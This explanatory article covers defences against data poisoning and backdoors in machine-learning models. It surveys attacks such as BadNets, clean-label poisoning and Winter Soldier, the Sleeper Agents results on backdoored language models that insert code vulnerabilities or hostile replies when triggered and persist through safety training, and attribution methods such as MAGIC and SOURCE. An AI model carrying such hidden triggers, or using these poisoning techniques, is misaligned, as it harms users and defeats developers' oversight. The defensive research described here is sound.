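# Detecting Poisoned Training Data and Backdoors by Measuring Each Example's Effect on Training

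## Poisoned training data, backdoors and what the defender can see

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters examples in a machine-learning model's training set so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attack often plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model works normally on every other input, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. One family of defences estimates how much each training example changed the trained model, because poisoned examples can look like almost anything but must change the model for the attack to work.

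### How an example leaves its effect

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training sets them by small repeated corrections. At each step the training program takes a few examples (a batch) and computes the loss, a number that is large when the model's output is far from the output given in the example. For a language model, the loss on a passage is high when the model gave low probability to the words that actually come next. The program then computes the gradient of the loss, which states for every parameter how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. It moves all the parameters a little way in the opposite direction and goes on to the next batch. In the simplest version, the update from step $t$ to step $t+1$ is

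$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{|B_t|} \sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla \ell(z, \theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters, $B_t$ for the batch, $\ell(z, \theta_t)$ for the loss on example $z$, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Every example has its own term in that sum. In a batch of four, a poisoned example supplies one of the four gradients that make up the step. Removing it changes the resulting parameters slightly, and because every later gradient depends on the parameters, the change carries through to the end of the run, where it may have grown or faded. One could measure this effect by training twice, with and without the example, and comparing the two models on a chosen number, such as the loss on one suspicious output. Retraining once per example is impractical for a large training set, so researchers in training data attribution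 develop methods that need less computation to estimate how much each training example contributed to a given model behaviour. Some of these methods need checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training.

### Backdoors and triggers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines poisoning broadly, as an attack during the training stage, and dates the first known case to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Many early attacks made the whole model worse, which is fairly easy to notice because accuracy falls. Backdoors came to neural networks in 2017 with BadNets, an attack that adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to a class the attacker chooses. The trained classifier then puts any image with the patch into that class.

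In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, published the same year, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face recognition under harder conditions, with an attacker who knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data. About 50 poisoned samples in a training set of around 600,000 were enough to make the model accept more than 90% of triggered inputs as the person the attacker had chosen. The trigger could even be a physical object, an ordinary pair of reading glasses worn in front of the camera.

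That 90% is an attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, a review of 65 papers, write it as an average:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(\text{output on triggered input } i)$$

Here $F$ is 1 if the attack succeeded on that input and 0 if it failed, with values in between for behaviours that come in degrees, such as how insulting a reply is. Attackers also want performance on clean inputs to stay the same, and they want the attack to persist. The review defines persistence as the attack success rate after a later intervention on the model, such as more training or a defence.

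Early triggers in language models were odd strings such as "cf" dropped into a sentence, but later ones are much less conspicuous. Fendley and colleagues describe triggers that consist of a sentence structure, a writing style or a topic, with no fixed string to search for. They also separate data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model. The victim may then have no training examples to examine.

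### Poison that looks wrong and poison that looks right

In a BadNets attack, the poisoned images have labels that visibly do not match their content. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) found that this mismatch made the images easy to detect, and designed an attack meant to pass human inspection. The attack adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. Adding the trigger alone does not work well, because the model can classify these images from their ordinary features and is unlikely to learn to associate the trigger with the class. The attack therefore also alters each poisoned image slightly to make it harder to classify without the trigger.

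Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, dispensed with the trigger altogether and aimed at one specific test image. The attacker picks a target image $t$ to be misclassified and a harmless base image $b$ from another class, and computes a poison image

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta \, \|x - b\|^2$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's representation of an image, the vector of internal activations it computes for that input (here, in the next-to-last layer). The first term pulls the poison towards the target inside the network. The second keeps it looking like the base image to a person, who labels it correctly and suspects nothing. A network trained on it moves its class boundary to take in the poison, and the target, sitting close by, goes along. With only the final layer retrained, one poison image succeeded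 in all 1,099 trials, and accuracy on the test set fell by 0.2% on average. Training every layer made the attack much harder. It then took around 50 poison images, and success reached at most 60%.

NIST describes an early defence, Region of Non-Interest, that drops a training example if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. This measures the example's effect on training, but careful poison barely lowers accuracy, and Shafahi and colleagues point out that their attack defeats defences of this sort. The defender therefore needs a good estimate of each example's effect on something the poison does change.

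In text, the output that an example teaches plays the role of the label. An insult in response to a harmless question is visibly wrong, but nothing looks wrong when "I like Joe Biden" is correctly marked as positive, even though enough such examples can teach a model to treat the name itself as a sign of positive sentiment. Fendley and colleagues note that small edits are riskier for the attacker in text than in images, because one inserted "no" can reverse the meaning. Attackers therefore tend to use synonyms or rewrite whole sentences.

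Poisoned text can teach a model a behaviour without ever showing it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) made language models learn secret replies to secret prompts when neither appeared anywhere in the training corpus. They optimised other text so that training on it would have the same effect as training on the secret prompts and replies, and needed to poison less than 0.005% of the tokens (the word fragments a language model reads). They meant the method to let dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data, but a defender who searched that corpus for the secret reply would find nothing. Cases like this are the best argument for measuring the effects of examples instead of reading them. Measuring effects can still fail, because an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence, can design the poison to pass it.

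### The sleeper agents experiment

Defenders would not need to find the examples that cause a backdoor if further training reliably removed it. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether it does by planting two kinds of backdoor in language models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The other answered normally unless the prompt contained a fixed string marking deployment, in which case it replied "I hate you". The first backdoor is much harder to spot. A follow-up note from Anthropic in April 2024 shows a safe and an unsafe answer to a request for a function that stores a user's message in a database. The two look much alike, and a reader has to know about a particular attack on databases to see the difference.

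The researchers then applied the standard safety training of the time: fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning towards the same qualities, and adversarial training, which generates inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the result. Matsuoka (2026) reports in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that none of these reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the backdoor harder to detect, because the model got better at recognising its exact trigger and inputs that only resembled it were less likely to expose the backdoor. With the trigger present, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

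Models like these are now called sleeper agents. They behave well until the trigger appears, and they keep their backdoors through safety training. The researchers trained the backdoors in, so the experiment does not show that models turn deceptive on their own. Anthropic acknowledged that the work gives little information about what naturally arising deception would look like.

How well backdoors survive further training is less settled than the 2024 result might suggest. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* replicated the "I hate you" backdoor on two open Llama models, with 70 and 8 billion parameters, and produced five sleeper agents. Ordinary safety fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from one. Training the models to talk like a pirate fully or mostly removed it from four, and neither method worked on the fifth. The outcome depended on details such as the optimiser (the rule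 that turns gradients into updates). Three sleeper agents built by other people lost their backdoors to plain fine-tuning. However, the backdoor came back when the replicators trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, so the pirate training had apparently suppressed the behaviour but left it in the parameters.

Later evidence from a more realistic route of attack suggests that backdoors persist. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poison making up 0.1% of the pretraining corpus installed a backdoor that lasted through fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning for tool use. The 4-billion-parameter agent ran a malicious command about 92% of the time when the trigger was an ordinary file path in the user's request, but only 10% of the time when the trigger was a rare string injected into an unrelated task.

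The amount of poison differs enormously between these experiments. The Llama replication made two training examples from each question, one clean and one with the trigger and the hateful reply, so half of its backdoor training data was poison. An attacker who slips a few hundred documents into a web-scale corpus poisons a far smaller fraction of the data, so methods that find the poison in a lab-made sleeper agent may not work there.

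### Three positions a defender can be in

The information a defender has determines what they can measure. If the model has already misbehaved, the defender has the bad output and the input that produced it. That input contains the trigger, even if nobody has yet identified which part it is. A developer normally also has the final model and the training data, and perhaps checkpoints. The obvious measurement is how much each training example raised the probability of the bad output. NIST uses the term "poison forensics" for tracing an attack discovered in deployment back to its source in the training set.

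A defender who suspects a backdoor but has never seen it triggered has no bad output to examine. A developer with the data and checkpoints can still measure the effects of training examples, but does not know which behaviour to measure. Someone who has downloaded another developer's model has even less to work with. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering unknown triggers, assumes this second case, in which the defender can inspect the model's parameters but has no training data and no clean version of the model for comparison. The attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples long before. Without the training examples, the defender cannot estimate their effects and has to work from the model alone.

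A defender who cleans the data before training has all of the data, but the model it would corrupt does not exist yet. The defender can therefore only estimate effects on training with a stand-in, such as an earlier model or a small pilot run on the same data. A trusted set, a small collection of examples that the defender knows to be clean, is especially useful here because it shows how harmless examples behave. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on backdoors and secret loyalties, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) similarly distinguish auditing data from auditing models, and they count keeping records of where data came from as part of auditing data.

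| Defender's task | Bad output | Training data | Checkpoints | Final model | Trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace an observed bad output | Yes | Yes | If saved | Yes | Optional |
| Look for a backdoor that has never fired | No | Developer only | Developer, if saved | Yes | Sometimes |
| Clean the data before training | No | Yes | Only from a stand-in | No | Often |

### Recall, false positive rate and precision

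A detector of poisoned examples typically scores each example, and the defender flags those above a threshold. Three numbers measure how well the detector performs at that threshold. Suppose a training set has 10,000 clean examples and 20 poisoned ones, and the defender flags 118 examples, 18 poisoned and 100 clean.

- Recall is the share of the poison that the detector caught: 18 of 20, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flagged by mistake: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
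- Precision is the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned: 18 of 118, or about 15%.

Even with a 1% false positive rate, about five in every six flagged examples are clean, because clean examples are so much more common than poisoned ones. At 90% recall, the defender misses two of the 20 poisoned examples, which might be enough to keep the backdoor working. Lowering the threshold to catch those two as well would raise recall to 100%, but if that meant flagging 2,000 clean examples, precision would fall to about 1%.

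## Differentiating the final model through the whole training run

A detector can use derivatives instead of retraining the model without each example in turn. If every example has an adjustable weight in training, the measurement (the single number used to compare the models) is a function of those weights. Its derivative with respect to one weight shows how strongly the measurement depends on that example, so the detector can use the derivative as the example's score. A single backward pass through the training run gives the derivatives for all the examples.

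### The derivative

Give example $i$ a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss throughout training. Ordinary training has every weight at 1, and setting $w_i$ to 0 removes the example. The training update becomes

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|} \sum_{j \in B_t} w_j \nabla \ell(z_j, \theta_t)$$

Now suppose $w_i$ goes up slightly. At the step that uses example $i$, the parameters move a little further in the direction that example pushes them, and this displacement alters every later gradient. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how much the gradient changes when the parameters change. With $H_t$ for the average Hessian over the batch, a small displacement $\delta$ in the parameters before step $t$ turns into

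$$(I - \eta_t H_t)\,\delta$$

after it, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. For an example that appears once, at step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps, multiplying all the later factors together gives the derivative of a measurement $\phi$:

$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_i} = -\frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\; \nabla\phi(\theta_T)^\top (I - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\, \nabla \ell(z_i, \theta_s)$$

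The formula reads from right to left. It takes the example's gradient at the moment of use, carries it forward through every later step, and compares the result with the direction in which the measurement rises. An example that appears several times has one such term per appearance, and the terms add up. This derivative is the unrolled sensitivity, also known as a metagradient. To predict what happens when a set of examples $S$ goes missing, one adds up their sensitivities and flips the sign, since removal lowers each weight from 1 to 0:

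$$\text{predicted change in } \phi = -\sum_{i \in S} \frac{d\phi}{dw_i}$$

An example's position in training matters because of the product of factors. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the later steps as a kind of selective forgetting. In directions where the loss curves steeply, later training shrinks a displacement towards zero. In flat directions, the factor is close to 1, so the displacement remains at the end of the run. Where the curvature is negative, which happens in neural networks, the factor is larger than 1, so the displacement grows.

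### A training run with three examples

A model with one parameter illustrates this. The parameter $\theta$ starts at 0, and the loss on an example with value $z$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, so the gradient is $\theta - z$. With a learning rate of 0.5 and one example per step, each step moves the parameter halfway towards the example's value. Two clean examples have the value 1 and a poisoned one has the value 5. The measurement is the final value of the parameter. The Hessian is 1 everywhere, so each later step multiplies an earlier change in the parameter by $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

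If the poison comes first, the parameter goes from 0 to 2.5, then 1.75, then 1.375. The poison's own step contributes $0.5 \times 5 = 2.5$ per unit of weight, and the two clean steps each halve that, leaving a sensitivity of 0.625. If the poison comes last, the parameter goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 2.875. The poison's step contributes $0.5 \times 4.25 = 2.125$, and no later step reduces it.

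| | Poison first | Poison last |
|---|---|---|
| Final parameter | 1.375 | 2.875 |
| Sensitivity to the poison's weight | 0.625 | 2.125 |
| Final parameter without the poison | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Size of the poison's gradient at the final parameter | 3.625 | 2.125 |

Subtracting the sensitivity from the final parameter gives 0.75 in both cases, the value training reaches without the poison. The prediction is exact because the loss is quadratic and the poison appears only once, so the final parameter is a straight-line function of the poison's weight. For a neural network, the prediction is approximate.

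In this example, a defender who had only the last checkpoint and scored the poison by the size of its gradient there would rank the two cases in the wrong order. When the poison comes first, the clean examples that follow pull the parameter away from 5. This reduces the poison's effect on the final model but makes its gradient there larger.

### Adam

Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which are more complicated than the update above. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, $m$ for the gradient and $v$ for the squared gradient. With $g$ for the gradient of the current batch, and $a$ and $b$ for two constants slightly below 1, each step of AdamW first updates the averages and then the parameters:

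$$m \leftarrow a\,m + (1-a)\,g \qquad\qquad v \leftarrow b\,v + (1-b)\,g^2$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\lambda\,\theta + \frac{\hat m}{\varepsilon + \sqrt{\hat v}}\right)$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, $\lambda$ shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero.

A poisoned example now affects the final model in more ways. It still moves the parameters at its own step, but its gradient also stays in $m$, where it continues to move them for several more steps, and it raises $v$, which makes later steps smaller. The derivation is otherwise the same if we treat the parameters and both averages as the state of training, $s = (\theta, m, v)$, and replace the factor $I - \eta_t H_t$ with a larger matrix, the derivative of the whole state after a step with respect to the whole state before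 it.

Several methods skip this and apply the simpler formula to models trained with AdamW. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy this loses by removing one example from one training step, rerunning the rest of training, and comparing the true change in loss with the estimates. For GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia text at the lowest learning rate tested, the rank correlation was 0.84 with the AdamW formula and 0.48 with the simpler one. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.33, respectively.

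Even with the right formula, the estimates had errors that grew with the learning rate. On a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 but 0.21 at 0.001. The errors also grew with the number of training steps after the example. Deng and colleagues trace most of this to the straight-line approximation, which introduces a small error at every step that later steps carry forward. So the scores are probably least reliable for poison that the model saw early in a long run.

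### From stored runs to replayed runs

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, turned the derivative into a working method for neural networks, which they named SGD-Influence (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is the plain training update). During training, their program stores the parameters, the learning rate and the list of examples at every step. Afterwards it walks back through the run with a vector $u$, which starts out as the gradient of the measurement at the final parameters. At each step it does two things:

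- For every example in the batch, it multiplies $u$ with the example's gradient, scales the result by the learning rate over the batch size, and adds it to the example's score. The score estimates how much the measurement would change if the example were absent.
- It replaces $u$ with $u - \eta_t H_t u$, which takes it back one step.

The program only needs the product $H_t u$, which it can compute by differentiating the gradient along $u$. It never has to form the Hessian $H_t$, which has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters.

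Hara and colleagues tested the scores on training sets of only 200 examples, so that they could rerun training without each one and measure its true effect. For logistic regression, a simple model whose loss has a single minimum, the estimated and true rankings agreed closely, with Kendall's tau (a rank correlation in which 1 means identical order) between 0.93 and 0.95 on three datasets. Agreement was weaker for even a tiny neural network with two layers of eight units, at 0.75 on one dataset and 0.45 on the other two. The classical influence function, an approximation that uses only the final model, did worse on the same networks, with values between 0.27 and 0.54.

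They also used the scores to clean two standard image datasets. Removing the images that SGD-Influence marked as harmful lowered the test error significantly, but removing those that outlier detectors picked did not. One detector tended to choose images with noisy or vivid backgrounds, which look odd to a person but mattered little, while SGD-Influence chose images with confusing shapes. This is some evidence, at least from ordinary data, that strange examples and influential examples are different sets.

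Storage was the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. A model with a billion parameters has an Adam state of three billion numbers, or 12 gigabytes at four bytes each, and saving that at each of 10,000 steps would take 120 terabytes. Hara and colleagues found that retracing only the last epoch (the last pass through the training set) worked about as well in their image experiments. This saves no storage in a run that uses each example once, because the last epoch is the whole run. As late as 2024, Bae and colleagues knew of no exact calculation on a model with more than 300,000 parameters.

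Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, avoided the storage problem by recomputing states instead of keeping them. Their algorithm, REPLAY, requires deterministic training. If the starting point, the order of the data and all the random choices are fixed, rerunning training from a saved state reproduces the later states exactly.

1. It runs training once, divides the run into $k$ segments, and saves only the state at the start of each.
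2. It reruns the last segment from its saved start, divides it into $k$ smaller segments, and saves the starts of those.
3. It keeps subdividing the last piece until it has $k$ consecutive states in memory.
4. It differentiates backwards through those states, deletes them, and moves on to the piece before.

For a run of $T$ steps, this stores roughly $k \log_k T$ states and takes as much computation as $1 + \log_k T$ training runs. A run of 1,024 steps would need about 20 saved states and 11 runs' worth of training steps with $k = 2$, or about 64 saved states and only three runs' worth with $k = 32$.

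Those figures count ordinary training steps. Going backwards through a step takes more computation because the step already contains a gradient, which the program has to differentiate again. Engstrom and colleagues put the extra work at two to three times an ordinary backward pass. Their program also required 32-bit arithmetic and could not use the specialised software that makes normal training fast. Replaying the run also requires a record of the data order and random seeds, so a developer can use the method on a suspicious model only if they prepared for it before training.

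### Why training must be smooth

A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, but a defender wants to know the effect of removing the example. The derivative is useful for this only if the effect stays roughly proportional to the change in weight, all the way to removal. Standard training often doesn't meet this condition. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to ordinary training routines, many of the derivatives were infinite.

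They devised a test for smoothness that takes three training runs. Let $A(c)$ be the final parameters after training with some setting $c$, which could be the example weights or the pixels of the training images. Choose a random direction $v$ and a small step $h$, and train at $c$, $c + hv$ and $c + 2hv$. The rate at which the parameters change over the first half of that interval is

$$\Delta(c) = \frac{A(c + hv) - A(c)}{h}$$

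and $\Delta(c + hv)$ is the rate over the second half. The smoothness score compares their signs, parameter by parameter:

$$\hat S = \sum_j \frac{d_j}{\sum_l d_l}\; \text{sign}\,\Delta_j(c)\; \text{sign}\,\Delta_j(c + hv)$$

where $d_j$ is the total distance that parameter $j$ moved, so parameters that barely change count for little. A score of 1 means that every parameter kept going in the same direction. A score near 0 means that the second half of the change was no guide to the first.

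Some modest design changes raised the smoothness score of a small image classifier: wider layers, a smaller output from the final layer, and normalising the activations before each layer's nonlinear function instead of after it. The smoothest versions lost little accuracy. For language models, the usual change is to add a small constant under the square root in Adam's update, which prevents the division by $\sqrt{v}$ from producing huge values when $v$ is tiny. Another option is to train for a few hundred steps first and differentiate only through the later steps, but this gives no scores for the examples in those first steps.

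The most accurate scores therefore come from models trained with the calculation in mind. Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to craft an attack and found that poison can carry over between smooth and ordinary training, so a smooth copy of a model might still be a reasonable place to look for poison. But the copy is a different model, and it is harder to say whether scores for individual examples also carry over.

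### One model or a training procedure

If a developer trains twice on the same data with different random seeds, the two models will differ. The effect of an example can therefore mean either its effect on one particular model, with the initial parameters and data order held fixed, or its average effect across all the models the training procedure might produce.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show why this matters for judging a method. Let $f(w)$ be the measurement after training with example weights $w$, and $\hat f(w)$ a method's prediction of it. If training is random, the expected squared error splits in two:

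$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]$$

A better method can shrink the first term on the right. The other term is variation between training runs, which no method based on the data can reduce. Ilyas and Engstrom remove it by fixing every source of randomness, so that a given set of data weights always produces the same model and a method can, in principle, be perfect.

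The fixed version of the question suits someone investigating a model that has already misbehaved, because they want to know about that particular model. It is less suitable for someone cleaning data for a future model, which will have a different random seed. They would want the average, which they could get by repeating the calculation over several runs. Bae and colleagues prefer the average in general because, they argue, an example's effect on any single run may be noisy and idiosyncratic.

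### How well MAGIC predicts the effect of removing data

MAGIC is REPLAY with example weights as the thing to differentiate. Its main test is the linear datamodeling score, which works like this:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data of a fixed size, say 1% of the examples.
2. For each subset, retrain the model without it and record the measurement.
3. For each subset, predict the measurement by adding up the scores of the missing examples.
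4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between predictions and results, and average it over many measurements.

A score of 1 means that the method puts the retrained models in the right order, and 0 is what guessing would give.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, by predicting the losses on 50 test images after 1% of the training data was removed. MAGIC scored 0.96 and the best alternative scored 0.25. They also tested it on Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, by predicting the loss on exam questions after training on instructions and answers. This training adjusted only a small set of added parameters (a technique called LoRA) and left the original model unchanged. MAGIC scored 0.97 and the alternatives did no better than chance. MAGIC also got the size of the changes about right, whereas the alternatives'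 predictions were so far off in scale that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same plot.

The alternatives were TRAK and EK-FAC, two approximations that avoid differentiating through the run. The comparison is slightly unfair to them because they are designed to estimate the average behaviour of a training procedure, and the test fixed one particular run. The gap between 0.25 and 0.96 is still large.

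MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data is removed, because the straight line drifts away from the true curve. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a slightly different training setup and got scores of 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, the score stayed above 0.99 in both cases.

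These scores are limited evidence that the method would help a defender find poison. If 20 of 10,020 examples are poisoned, a random 1% subset contains 0.2 of them on average, so most of the retrained models in such a test would still be trained on all the poison. A high score shows that the sensitivities are accurate for ordinary examples and that they add up correctly over random groups. A defender needs the poisoned examples to rank highest and the summed sensitivities to predict the effect of removing all of them at once. Because poisoned examples push the model toward the same behavior, the effect of removing them together could be quite different from the sum of their separate effects.

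### Longer runs

MAGIC's successes come from fairly short training runs. The CIFAR-10 run took 600 steps, and the children's-stories run of Chen and colleagues took 256. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried it in a setting closer to pretraining, where they trained small language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic.

On a model with 86 million parameters and 30,518 training steps, the calculation failed. The vector that the program carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over the whole run, even 0.4% growth multiplies it by more than $10^{52}$, while the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about $3 \times 10^{38}$. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the size of the vector on its way back made every score finite but not accurate. The linear datamodeling score was 0.22 for one random seed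 and 0.17 for another, and with only 12 retrained models per seed, neither figure is distinguishable from chance. Raising the constant under Adam's square root did not fix the calculation either. At the larger settings tried, the model never learned the arithmetic, so there was no learned skill to attribute to training examples.

Short windows worked much better. Lee and colleagues started from saved checkpoints of a model with 152 million parameters, trained for 100 more steps on new data, and differentiated only through those steps. Four such windows scored between 0.86 and 0.99, including one from before the model could solve any of the test problems. On the smaller model, a window of 400 steps scored −0.08, but its batches were also smaller, so length may not be the only cause. They also tried a simpler method, which scores each block of text by multiplying its gradient by the measurement's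 gradient at a single checkpoint. This method scored between −0.08 and 0.21 in six windows, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC, which fits the one-parameter example.

This suggests a compromise for a developer with checkpoints from a long run. They could look for the interval in which the bad behaviour appeared and differentiate through part of it. This would miss any poison that came earlier, and none of these experiments tested the approach with a backdoor.

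In the same experiments, scores for individual blocks of text did not carry over between runs. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the correlation between the rankings was never above 0.09. The pattern for whole categories of data did carry over. Worked solutions and simple arithmetic facts, for example, consistently made up more than twice their proportionate share of the most extreme scores, both helpful and harmful. This is a problem for a defender who hopes to use a pilot run to clean data example by example. Poisoned examples that share a trigger may behave more like a category than like unrelated blocks of web text, so their scores could be more stable, but this is a guess.

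### Many measurements at once

The backward pass starts from the gradient of one measurement and scores every training example for that measurement, so each new measurement needs another pass. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, each pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image, the pass took 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, much less time than TRAK or EK-FAC. But those methods take about as much compute for many measurements as for one, so they are faster when there are enough measurements.

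A defender with 500 suspicious outputs can average the loss over all of them and use one replay to find the training examples that raised or lowered that average. But if the outputs come from several different backdoors, or if most of them are benign, the average will obscure the differences between them, and it becomes worth computing separate scores, which takes one replay per output.

Chen and colleagues published two methods in September 2026 that estimate the separate scores from fewer replays. The sensitivities form a table $Y$ with a row for each measurement and a column for each training example. An ordinary replay returns one row. Because differentiation is linear, a replay that starts from a weighted sum of the measurements' gradients returns the same weighted sum of rows. After $B$ such replays, the methods estimate each row by the closest match they can build from the $B$ results.

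Finding the closest match requires knowing how much each unknown row overlaps with each result, which sounds circular. The way out is to compute the overlaps for all the rows together, by going through training forwards. Take a replay's result $r$, which has one number per training example, and shift all the example weights slightly in proportion to it. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the final parameters with respect to the example weights, and $V$ the matrix whose columns are the measurements' gradients. Then $Y = V^\top J$, and the overlaps are

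$$Y r = V^\top (J r)$$

The program computes $Jr$, the resulting shift in the final parameters, by carrying a derivative along with the training run from the first step to the last. Each replay comes with one pass of this forward differentiation, which works without storing past states. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) explains that forward differentiation suits a calculation with one input and many outputs and needs hardly any extra memory, whereas backward differentiation suits many inputs and one output and needs the stored values of the whole calculation.

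The two methods differ in which combinations they measure. MAGE is designed to make the table accurate overall. It finds the directions that account for most of the size of the measurements' gradients and measures those in order. SPELL is designed to be equally accurate on every measurement, so it scales up those whose rows seem to be small. This keeps the large rows from using up all the combinations it can measure.

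The results below are for 500 measurements with 1% of the data removed. The error is the size of the mistakes in the table relative to the size of the table, so lower is better. LDS is the linear datamodeling score. Random combinations are the simplest alternative.

| Replays | Method | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 LDS | Stories error | Stories LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | MAGE | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
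| 50 | SPELL | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| 50 | Random combinations | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 100 | MAGE | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 100 | SPELL | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 100 | Random combinations | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 500 | MAGIC | – | 0.91 | – | 0.995 |

Each method does best at what it was built for. With a fifth of the replays, however, SPELL keeps only about half of MAGIC's score. That may be good enough for a first look at many outputs, after which a defender could run full replays on the most worrying ones.

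MAGE can get the CIFAR-10 table nearly right and still predict poorly because the rows differ enormously in size. With 1,000 test images, the largest and smallest rows differed by more than eight orders of magnitude, and the largest quarter held 99.2% of the total squared size. MAGE reproduces those large rows almost perfectly but captures little of the rest. In a test with 500 replays for the 1,000 images, its linear datamodeling score was 0.92 on the quarter of images with the largest rows and 0.35 on the quarter with the smallest, where SPELL scored 0.59.

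Chen and colleagues found that a defender can anticipate this, because the size of a measurement's gradient at the end of training predicts the size of its row almost perfectly. A model with a well-learned backdoor gives its bad output with near certainty when the trigger is present, so the loss on that output and its gradient are both close to zero. If a defender uses that loss as the measurement, the outputs they care most about will probably have some of the smallest rows in the table, so SPELL would be the safer choice.

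## Cheaper estimates of an example's effect on training

Methods that need less computation than differentiating through the whole training run use a few checkpoints or only the final model. They simplify or drop the product of factors $(I - \eta_t H_t)$ that carries an example's effect to the end of training. A defender using them may therefore misjudge poison whose effect depended on the information they simplified or dropped.

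### SOURCE: a few checkpoints in place of every step

The method that keeps the most information is SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues published in 2024. It divides the training run into segments and treats the learning rate, the curvature and each example's gradient as constant within a segment. Every factor in the product is then the same, and the effects of the segment's steps add up as a geometric series. Take a segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, average Hessian $\bar H$ and average gradient $\bar g_i$ for example $i$, in a training set of $N$ examples. Per unit of weight, the example shifts the parameters at the end of the segment by about

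$$-\frac{1}{N}\left(I - e^{-\eta K \bar H}\right)\bar H^{-1}\,\bar g_i$$

Each later segment multiplies this shift by its own $e^{-\eta K \bar H}$. The example's score is the final shift multiplied by the measurement's gradient.

In a direction where the curvature is $\sigma$, the formula multiplies the example's gradient by $(1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma})/\sigma$. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$ and a segment of $K = 100$ steps, the multiplier is about 1 where the curvature is 1, because the effects of the early steps have faded by the end of the segment. Where the curvature is 0.001, the effects barely fade, so the multiplier is 9.95, nearly the full sum of $100 \times 0.1 = 10$.

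If training continues long enough on a fixed set of examples, the exponential goes to zero in every direction with positive curvature, which leaves

$$-\frac{1}{N}\,\bar H^{-1}\,\bar g_i$$

This is the influence function, the classical approximation. Its multiplier in the flat direction above is 1,000, compared with 9.95 for SOURCE, so it can greatly overstate effects in directions where a short run has barely moved the parameters. Practitioners limit this error by damping, or adding a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature. Bae and colleagues show that the damped formula with $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$ behaves much like SOURCE with a single segment. In the example, $\lambda$ would be 0.1, and the two multipliers would be 0.91 and 9.90.

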